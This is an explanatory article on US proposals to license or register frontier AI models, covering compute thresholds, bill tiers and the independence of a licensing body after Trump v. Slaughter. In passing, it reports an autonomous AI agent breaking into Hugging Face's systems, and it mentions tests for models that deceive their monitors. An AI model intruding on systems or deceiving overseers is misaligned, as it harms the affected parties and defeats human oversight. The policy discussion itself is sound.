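# Licensing AI models through an independent oversight body: registration, safety review and the censorship objection

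## What licensing an AI model means and where the idea came from

AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation under which a developer would need official permission to develop, release or use a powerful AI model. Governments have long required similar approval before companies can sell medicines or operate aircraft, banks and nuclear plants. No federal statute in the United States applies that rule to AI models. The policy question is whether to require permission before a powerful model is released, or to let developers release it freely and hold them responsible afterwards for any harm.

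The case for requiring permission rests largely on timing. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), argued that AI harms can spread too fast for later enforcement to stop them, and that fines neither repair the damage nor deter the next offence. Opponents worry about the burden on industry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The dispute is partly political and partly about the technical question of whether anyone can undo a release.

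Whether a developer can change or withdraw an AI model after release depends on who holds its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access, so they can change or withdraw those models later. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and cannot recall the copies, which makes a check before release more important and a mistaken approval harder to correct.

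Most licensing proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so drafters often use training compute instead. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and a common cutoff is 10^26. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. For example, an evaluation might measure how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, or check whether it tries to deceive the people monitoring it. Developers usually set out their evaluations in a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold.

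### Five rungs of regulation

People use the word "licensing" for several quite different duties. It helps to separate five of them, from the weakest to the strongest.

Under published disclosure, the developer makes its safety framework and test results public and reports serious incidents, but no official has to agree with any of it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS saw an emerging consensus on this kind of rule.

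Registration adds a duty to tell a public body who the developer is and what models it builds, but the developer still doesn't need permission. A registration rule can be worded much like a license. Under the July 2026 text of a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The penalty is $10,000 a day. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, not the safety of its models, and the provision gives the Commerce Department no power to reject a company whose paperwork is complete and true.

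Under mandatory testing without a veto, the developer must let the government or an outside assessor examine its models or its safety measures. A bad result gives officials information they may use under some other power or take to Congress, but it does not by itself stop a release.

Pre-release approval means that a developer may not release a specific model until an oversight body has reviewed and cleared it. Most people who talk about licensing a model mean this. If officials do nothing, the model normally stays off the market, whereas under weaker rules a developer that has completed its filing and testing may go ahead.

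A license to operate goes further still, because it applies to the company. A company without one may not do AI business at all, even if its next model is harmless, and a regulator can close the business by revoking the license. Bank charters work this way. A legislature can also require both a license for the company and approval for each risky model.

Lawmakers can include an emergency power to halt a model in a disclosure law as easily as in a licensing law. Under this power, the developer can proceed unless the government finds a danger and acts on it, whereas an approval requirement makes the developer get permission first. Several of the current American bills rely on such a power, which their supporters and critics sometimes wrongly describe as licensing.

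### From the 2023 hearing to the 2025 testing bill

The idea reached Congress from inside the industry. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to take a license away. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in that period. In June 2023 the executive director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency or organization to check how people use AI and to license AI software.

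Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee that heard Altman, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its senior minority member. Within four months they had their own plan, dated 7 September 2023 in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). The short outline had five pillars. The first was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, and the other four concerned legal liability for harm, export controls, transparency, and protections for consumers and children.

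The text of the first pillar, from the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, is brief enough to take apart. Two groups of companies would have to register: those developing sophisticated general-purpose models, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the example, and those developing models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. They would have to supply information about their models. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain four programs:

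- risk management;
- testing before deployment;
- data governance, meaning rules for how the company handles the data it uses;
- reporting of adverse incidents.

The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses and would cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general with their own enforcement powers. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators feared that the industry would capture the body or hire its staff away. The senators also wanted the body to track the economic effects of AI, including those on employment, and to run a public database of models and incidents under the transparency pillar.

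The senators put a "licensing regime" in the heading and a duty to register in the sentence below it, without explaining how the two fit together. Developers would have to maintain a testing program, so the oversight body would check that they tested their models, and perhaps how well, but the outline did not explicitly give the body the task of testing models itself. The senators also did not write that the body must clear each model before release. Read literally, the first pillar describes a license for companies, conditional on good internal practice. A bill drafted from it could have either required approval for each model or left that out.

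The framework did not lead to a licensing statute. CSET noted news reports that it would form the basis of a bill, but AGORA lists it as proposed and never enacted. According to CSIS, the federal government came to worry about overregulation and opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, while the focus of international meetings shifted from safety towards investment and adoption.

Hawley and Blumenthal later took a different approach, proposing strict mandatory testing in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of enactment and punish noncompliance with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). Any developer whose systems crossed a compute threshold would have to take part before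 putting a model on the market, Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's stated purpose, according to AGORA's copy of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give Congress data and lessons for later oversight.

The bill defers licensing to a plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days, which must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, according to the text on Congress.wiki. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, welcomed the plan as a push towards a permanent system and noted with approval that even nationalization is among the options for study. In 2023 the senators had wanted to license first and learn from the audits, but they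 now wanted to test first and let the results decide what a license should require. The later order is easier to defend, since a regulator that does not yet know which tests predict harm has little basis for refusing anyone a license, though it also means that developers keep releasing models while the government learns.

### The proposals at the end of 2026

Congress returned to the subject in earnest after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal then pressed for a vote on their 2025 bill, writing that industry-led evaluations "are not enough", as Solender reported. They did not get a vote, but other members proposed their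 own plans, which now cover most of the ladder.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Date | Status on 5 December 2026 | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | 23 July 2026 | In a House committee | Registration and mandatory outside assessment |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Trahan | 19 November 2026 | Obernolte has not joined | As above, with stronger state laws left in place |
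| Anthropic's draft bill | No sponsor; Anthropic wrote it | Leaked 16 October 2026 | Discussion draft | Mandatory outside assessment |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | 29 September 2025 | In a Senate committee | Mandatory government testing |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R), Don Beyer (D) | Outline 19 November 2026 | Discussion draft | Mandatory government testing, with a power to block |
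| American AI Security Act | Reps. Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | 10 November 2026 | In two House committees | Pre-release approval, with a deadline for the government |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | 3 December 2026 | Announced for introduction in the Senate | Pre-release approval |
| National AI Charter Act | Jayapal (D) | 1 October 2026 | Framework, not a bill | License to operate, plus approval of high-risk systems |

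The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that its two sponsors published in June and then split into 11 bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill would license assessors, not AI models. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safety measures are adequate, but it would not need clearance for a model. The government's strongest power would be for emergencies, when the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more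 than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds.

Trahan's revision changes the bill's effect on state law more than the level of oversight. The July text would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as risk transparency and outside audits, while the revision would displace only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

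Schiff's MONITOR Act is the nearest thing to the licensing that Altman described. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement on 3 December, and a day later Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called the bill a full licensing regime for advanced models, with approval required before release. Yet they judged the SAFE AI Act to be stronger. That act would place government evaluators inside the companies, test models even before internal use, hold every model to official safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. Whether a bill requires approval before release does not show how demanding its standard is. A regime that requires approval for every model but sets a low standard may restrain developers less than one that only gives the regulator power to block releases. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican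 sponsor, stated its aim modestly, saying companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The American AI Security Act is narrower. It would send covered models to the National Security Agency, which would look for capabilities that help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, as MeriTalk explains in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

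Jayapal's charter is much broader than any of these. It would also govern who sits on company boards, how companies deal with unions and which other businesses they may own. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company". Without a definition, nobody can tell how many firms would need a charter.

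Anthropic's draft, which the company circulated to lawmakers before Politico published it, is near the other end. Outside evaluators would assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that this might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to revise it. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes further and includes independent safety testing, with government authority to block unsafe models (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

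A few related proposals don't fit the ladder well or can't be placed on it yet. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI outright rather than license it. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 includes independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The framework could become pre-release approval or remain a duty to get audited, depending on who acts on a failed audit.

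None of these proposals is law. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Hashim and colleagues think, however, that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

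The censorship objection applies especially to pre-release approval. AI models produce text, images and code, so critics say that an official who can refuse a model can decide what the public may ask and read. American courts are deeply suspicious of government orders that stop expression in advance. Members of Congress have taken the general worry about censorship seriously. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act provided for a study of censorship and "jawboning", or informal official pressure, aimed at AI firms.

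## Which developers and models must register

Registration is a light duty, but a legislature still has to decide which developers and models it covers. In 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley relied on two examples, GPT-4 and facial recognition. That was enough for an outline, but a statute needs a test that a company's lawyers can apply, preferably before training starts. Drafters have tried four tests, based on the amount of computing that goes into a model, the company's finances, what the model can do, and what people will use it for.

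### Counting the training compute

Compute is the most popular test, mainly because a developer can work it out in advance from numbers it already needs for booking the hardware. It needs N, the number of parameters (another word for the weights), and D, the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A common rule of thumb then gives the training compute C:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

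A law with a cutoff of 10^26 training operations would cover a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training that model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Training a model with 7 × 10^10 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes only 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the cutoff, so the law would not cover it.

N must count only active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token. Many large models send each token through only part of the network. If the trillion-parameter model above used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training compute would fall to 1.2 × 10^25 and it would no longer be covered, although its developer could still advertise a trillion parameters.

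American drafters have largely agreed on a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that figure in the California, New York and Illinois legislation and in the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Utah's HB 286 also used the figure, but it died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

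A shared cutoff lets developers do one calculation for several jurisdictions, but it is not evidence that danger starts at 10^26. The research group Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the cutoff. If that is right, none of these laws and bills would cover GPT-4, the model the senators used as their example in 2023.

### Adding revenue and spending

Most of the American proposals use compute to decide who is covered and money to decide who has heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. The bill's printed text misprints the compute figure as "10×26", which would be 260 operations, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives it as 10^26.

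| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | The duties above, plus registration, a published safety framework and a yearly outside audit |
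| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a company's figures include those of its affiliates, and the test applies again on the first day of each month. AI spending includes development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. These rules make it harder for a company to stay below a threshold by splitting up or by recording training costs as a long-term investment.

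The definition of a large developer is weak because a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, spends $3 billion of it on training and sells nothing. It is a frontier developer and must report serious incidents, but it does not have to register, publish a safety framework or pay for an audit. The June draft was weaker still. It set a revenue floor of $50 million for every frontier developer, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, so the same laboratory would have had no obligations.

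An annual audit takes money and staff, which is a decent reason to spare small companies from it. That reason hardly applies to registration, because the form is short. Requiring every developer above the compute cutoff to register, whatever they earn, would improve the bill a good deal with little downside.

Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a risk-based framework. That fairly describes its aims, but compute, revenue and spending all measure size. A regulator can learn from revenue and spending which developers can afford compliance and which probably have many customers, but very little about whether a given model can help someone make a weapon.

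Jayapal's charter framework relies even more heavily on money. According to Broadband Breakfast, a company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority. Company value is an awkward test because investors can double it in a week without anyone changing a model, and an AI laboratory inside a larger corporation may have no separate value.

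The FRONTIER Act figures here come from the July bill. The full text of Trahan's revision had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the tiers could still change.

### Testing capability, or looking at the use

If regulators are worried about what a model can do, it makes sense to test its abilities directly. A law could cover any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon or that can break into a well-defended network on its own. It would then cover even a small model with either ability and exempt a large harmless one.

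If registration depended on a model's capability, a developer would have to train the model before finding out whether it had to register. If developers ran the tests themselves, a careless or dishonest one could also avoid registration by testing badly. Capability works better as a second criterion, applied after another has determined which models to test. The National Security Agency review in the American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, roughly follows this pattern, but it applies only to "covered" models, and the drafters still have to define "covered" by some other means.

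A use-based test covers models that a compute threshold would miss. A facial recognition system can be thousands of times smaller than a chatbot and still lead the police to arrest the wrong person. The second group in the 2023 framework was meant to cover such systems. Under the EU's AI Act, providers similarly register systems for listed high-risk uses in a database. The Act's rules on general-purpose models are separate.

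Use is a poor test for deciding which general-purpose models must register, because the developer does not choose how the model is used. The same model can draft a school newsletter or screen job applicants, and it is the employer who decides to use it for screening. Utah's bill avoided some of this difficulty by looking at the audience. It would have required large developers to have a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. A company can check whether its chatbot meets those criteria against its own records.

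### The European notification duty

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses compute less rigidly. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing well in advance, the second condition can require notice before training ends.

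The notification must include information showing that the model meets the test. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on factors such as its size, benchmark results and number of business users. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so this is registration rather than licensing.

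The European cutoff is a tenth of the American one. Training a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations, so its provider would have to notify the European Commission but would have no obligations under the FRONTIER Act. More importantly, the European cutoff only creates a presumption, so regulators can exempt a model above it or include one below it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, even if its test results are alarming.

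### What the compute count misses

After the initial training run, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used in this later training, so a model with 9 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has 1.1 × 10^26 in total and is covered. The formula above understates the computing used in reinforcement learning, because the model generates many attempts and learns from only some of them. The bill's definition does not make clear whether the computing used for discarded attempts counts, and a developer near the cutoff would have an incentive to leave it out.

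A count of training compute excludes the computing a model uses when it answers. Many models do better on hard problems when they reason for longer, which takes about two operations per parameter for each extra token. A customer with a large budget can therefore get better results from a model below the registration cutoff than its developer got in testing.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can pick up much of the teacher's ability, but the computation used to train the teacher counts toward the teacher's total, not the student's. Suppose the smaller model in the earlier example, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, learned entirely from text written by the trillion-parameter one. Writing 1.5 × 10^13 tokens would take the teacher about 3 × 10^25 operations. A recital in the EU Act includes the generation of synthetic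 training data in the total, which would put the student well over the European threshold but still under 10^26.

If a company distils its own registered model, officials already know the company. But an outsider can distil that model by sending it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. Officials may not know about the outsider, who may never have trained anything near the registration threshold.

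**Fine-tuning by others.** A company might download an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and use a tiny fraction of that compute to remove its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act adds the compute used for later changes to the original total, so one could read it as making the company a frontier developer, along with every hobbyist who adapts the same model. One could also read it as covering only the original developer, who has no idea what the company did. Under either reading, the spending test would keep nearly all modifiers off the register. As a rough boundary, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as a provider if the change took more than a third of the original compute, which here would be 4 × 10^25 operations. That rule would exempt hobbyists, but it would also exempt the company, because removing safeguards takes far less compute.

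Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the requirement halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and a fixed cutoff would miss it. The FRONTIER Act makes this problem worse because the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider both hardware and algorithmic efficiency. Cheaper hardware brings more companies over the cutoff and may justify raising it, but better algorithms put dangerous capabilities below the cutoff and justify lowering it. The European Commission may raise or lower its threshold.

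Sponsors of a one-way rule presumably want to reassure small developers that officials will not quietly extend the law to them. A floor written into the statute, say 10^25, would give much of that reassurance and still let officials lower the threshold as far as the floor.

A developer can use a strong model for its own research long before release, or never release it. Registration rules that apply only at release would miss such a model. The FRONTIER Act does better because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, and the ban on operating without registration extends to developing a model. Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and incident reports would have to state whether internal use was involved.

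The public would learn much less, because the report on each new model is due only when the developer deploys it. The bill counts a model as deployed only if the developer gives it to a third party, and excludes cases where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could therefore run its most capable model internally for a year without publishing anything about that particular model. European law has a larger gap, because its duties apply to models on the EU market, and a recital excludes purely internal processes that neither serve outside customers nor affect people's rights.

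Internal use matters most when the model helps build its successor. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models, to track how far AI systems can research and develop new models on their own. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for government support in developing tools to pace automated AI development. Tracking would give officials evidence about a kind of progress that a count of operations does not measure, although it is not the same as registration.

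**Foreign developers.** The FRONTIER Act applies to companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which is broad enough to cover a foreign company with American customers. Collecting a fine would be harder if the company had no American office or assets. The EU requires non-European providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union, but exempts providers of some open-weight models that do not pose systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act's registration provision has no such requirement, and once a foreign developer has posted a model's weights online, Americans can download them whether or not the developer registers. One country's register will therefore be most complete for the companies that its officials could most easily find without it.

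### What the register would hold and what officials could do with it

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would renew its filing of names, addresses, owners and contact persons each year, and sooner if the information changed materially or a frontier model changed owners. The ownership trigger is useful because a failing company might sell its model's weights, and officials would want to know who bought them.

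The ownership disclosure rules depend on whether the company's shares trade publicly. A private company would name everyone who holds 5 percent or more, or who held that much in the previous five years. A listed company would name only holders of 50 percent or more, so most listed companies would name nobody. US securities rules already make most holders of more than 5 percent of a listed company identify themselves, which reduces the difference in what is disclosed.

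It is less clear how much of this the public would see. The Under Secretary must publish "a list of large frontier developers" that have filed, without their contact information. The bill does not plainly require publishing the filings themselves or the owners' names, though expressly excluding contact information could imply that the rest should be public. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership and business information with state agencies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The June federal draft had left out that requirement.

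More strangely, the federal register would list companies but not models. Information about each model would be on the developer's own website, in the report due at release. That report covers matters such as intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results, but the bill does not list training compute among its contents. An official who read all the filings could not tell how close a company was to the cutoff, or whether it had a model in training. The European Commission, by contrast, must publish a list of models, while protecting trade secrets. The 2023 framework also called for a public database of models.

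With even a minimal register, officials would know whom to call about a reported stolen or runaway model and whom to name in an emergency order. They could check whether an auditor and a developer have a financial interest in each other, which the bill forbids, and whether a foreign investor has bought into a private laboratory. They would also know who owes a safety framework and an audit, and could notice when one fails to arrive. Without the register, they could not tell whether a company had failed to submit a report or had no duty to write one. A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly includes findings that describe developers' reporting as inconsistent and call for mandatory, standardized reports. A register would make those reports easier to compare because officials would know how many to expect.

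A register also gives officials a simple violation to prove. They have to show only that a company trained a model above the cutoff, met the money tests and did not file, not that the model is dangerous. The fine of $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million a year, only about 1 percent of the average annual AI spending of a developer at the bottom of the large tier. An injunction is a stronger remedy. The Attorney General can ask a court for one, and a company that ignored it would be in contempt of court. Whether the government may lawfully compel all of these disclosures is a separate constitutional question, but requiring a company's name and address is much easier to defend than requiring its opinion of its own risks.

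## Who runs the licensing body and what makes it independent

A few clerks could keep a register of AI developers, but a licensing body needs staff who can refuse to let one of the world's richest companies release its product and stand by that decision when the company or the White House objects. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 outline called for an "independent oversight body" but dealt mainly with independence from the industry.

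The body also needs protection from the president, who might want to help a friendly company or punish a hostile one. Traditionally, its leaders would serve fixed terms that the president cannot cut short without good cause. Conflict-of-interest rules, limits on taking industry jobs afterwards and secure funding help limit the companies' influence. A regulator also has its own interests. It may want a bigger budget and more to regulate, or it may refuse too many models because the public will blame it for a disaster but rarely for a delay. A legislature can counter these tendencies by setting a clear legal standard and requiring the body to publish its reasons.

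### Whether Congress can protect a commission from the president

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had alleged none of these. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court upheld the restriction because the commission's work was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress gave the heads of dozens of agencies similar protection, and anyone who proposed an independent AI commission in 2023 could expect Congress to protect its heads too.

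On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the law could not stop President Trump from firing the FTC's two Democratic members. He had told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officials who exercise it. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court, and Roberts treated this work as plainly executive. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

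The Court did not fully define executive power, but it said that an agency exercises such power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A body that writes safety standards, refuses to license models and fines developers would do that. Congress can still create an AI commission with several members, fixed terms and seats for both parties, but it almost certainly cannot stop the president from firing the members at will.

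The main exception is the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their job protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. The Congressional Research Service attributes the ruling to the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the ruling as narrow and stresses that the administration had not let the governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case. An AI regulator would probably gain little on either reading. The *Slaughter* opinion links the Fed's special position to the First and Second Banks of the United States, and AI licensing has no comparable history.

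The Court also accepted that some offices carry no executive power. Congress could therefore probably protect the members of a body that only tested models and reported its findings from removal by the president. Congress already has a similar body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be fired by the president. Under the FRONTIER Act, the GAO would report every year on the market for private assessors. It is the most independent institution in the bill, but it could not stop a model. After *Slaughter*, Congress can rarely give a body power over companies and also protect its members from the president.

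The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, quorum rules and supermajority votes among the other ways Congress can restrain a president. If a five-member commission could have at most three members from one party and needed four votes to act, the president's party could not decide a case alone. But a president who can fire members at will could fire enough of them to leave the commission without a quorum. No new model could then reach the market if each needed the commission's approval, while every new model could go ahead if the commission only had the power to halt them.

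Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take powers back from existing agencies, since a president would probably veto the bill. Congress has not yet given anyone the power to license AI models, so it can still decide how much of that power to give to officials the president controls. It could require a court order before the government blocks a model, as Anthropic's draft does, since the president cannot fire federal judges.

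State officials also don't answer to the president. California has enacted a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state set baseline standards and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A state regulator would answer to a governor who also has political interests, but a company that had won over the White House would still have to deal with California's regulator. Whether states keep that role depends on how far a federal law overrides state laws.

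### The administrators on offer

Most of the current federal proposals give the work to departments that the president already controls, and none relies on a commission like the old FTC.

| Proposal | Administrator | Main advantage | Main threat to its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce, who licenses private IVOs | Access to specialists outside government | Developers hire the IVOs |
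| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator, also relying on IVOs | Specialists advise, but officials approve | Depends on who chooses and pays the IVOs |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department, with government evaluators inside companies | Evaluators see models before internal use | Political control; evaluators may grow close to their hosts |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Weapons scientists, supercomputers and cleared staff | The department also promotes and uses AI |
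| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified knowledge of cyberattacks | Secrecy; the agency may want the same capabilities |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Experience with cyber emergencies | Political control |
| National AI Charter Act | Congress for the largest companies, a new federal authority for others | The president cannot fire Congress | Lobbying and campaign money |

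The FRONTIER Act does little to provide independence from the president. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives creates the post of Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions, which says the Commerce Secretary appoints the under secretary. It sets no fixed term and requires no Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. MeriTalk reported that a bipartisan Senate bill of December 2024 would have put an under secretary nominated by the White House in charge of a new AI Safety Review Office. Requiring a Senate vote would be a small addition to the FRONTIER Act and would make a wholly unqualified appointment less likely.

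An official whom a department head appoints and supervises is usually an "inferior officer" in constitutional law. The Court had allowed Congress to protect some inferior officers from dismissal. *Slaughter* did not expressly settle whether Congress still can, so Congress could try to give the Under Secretary some job security. That protection would cover the licensing of IVOs but not the emergency power, because only the Secretary, a politician, can suspend a company's work on a model. The Secretary must first consult the Under Secretary, the technical official, but can suspend the work even if the Under Secretary thinks the model is safe.

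The Energy Department has the strongest technical case for running the licensing body. It runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already employs people with the clearances to judge whether a model's answer about a bomb is right. But its laboratories also develop AI and work with AI companies, which gives the department a stake in the industry's success. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it doubted that one agency could both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. The promotional half later became part of the Energy Department. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict, since its basic job is to promote American business.

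The NSA would bring classified knowledge that no private assessor has. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so a model that finds new software flaws is both a danger to the public and a useful tool for the agency. An intelligence agency can publish few of its reasons, so it would be hard to tell a sound objection from a self-interested one.

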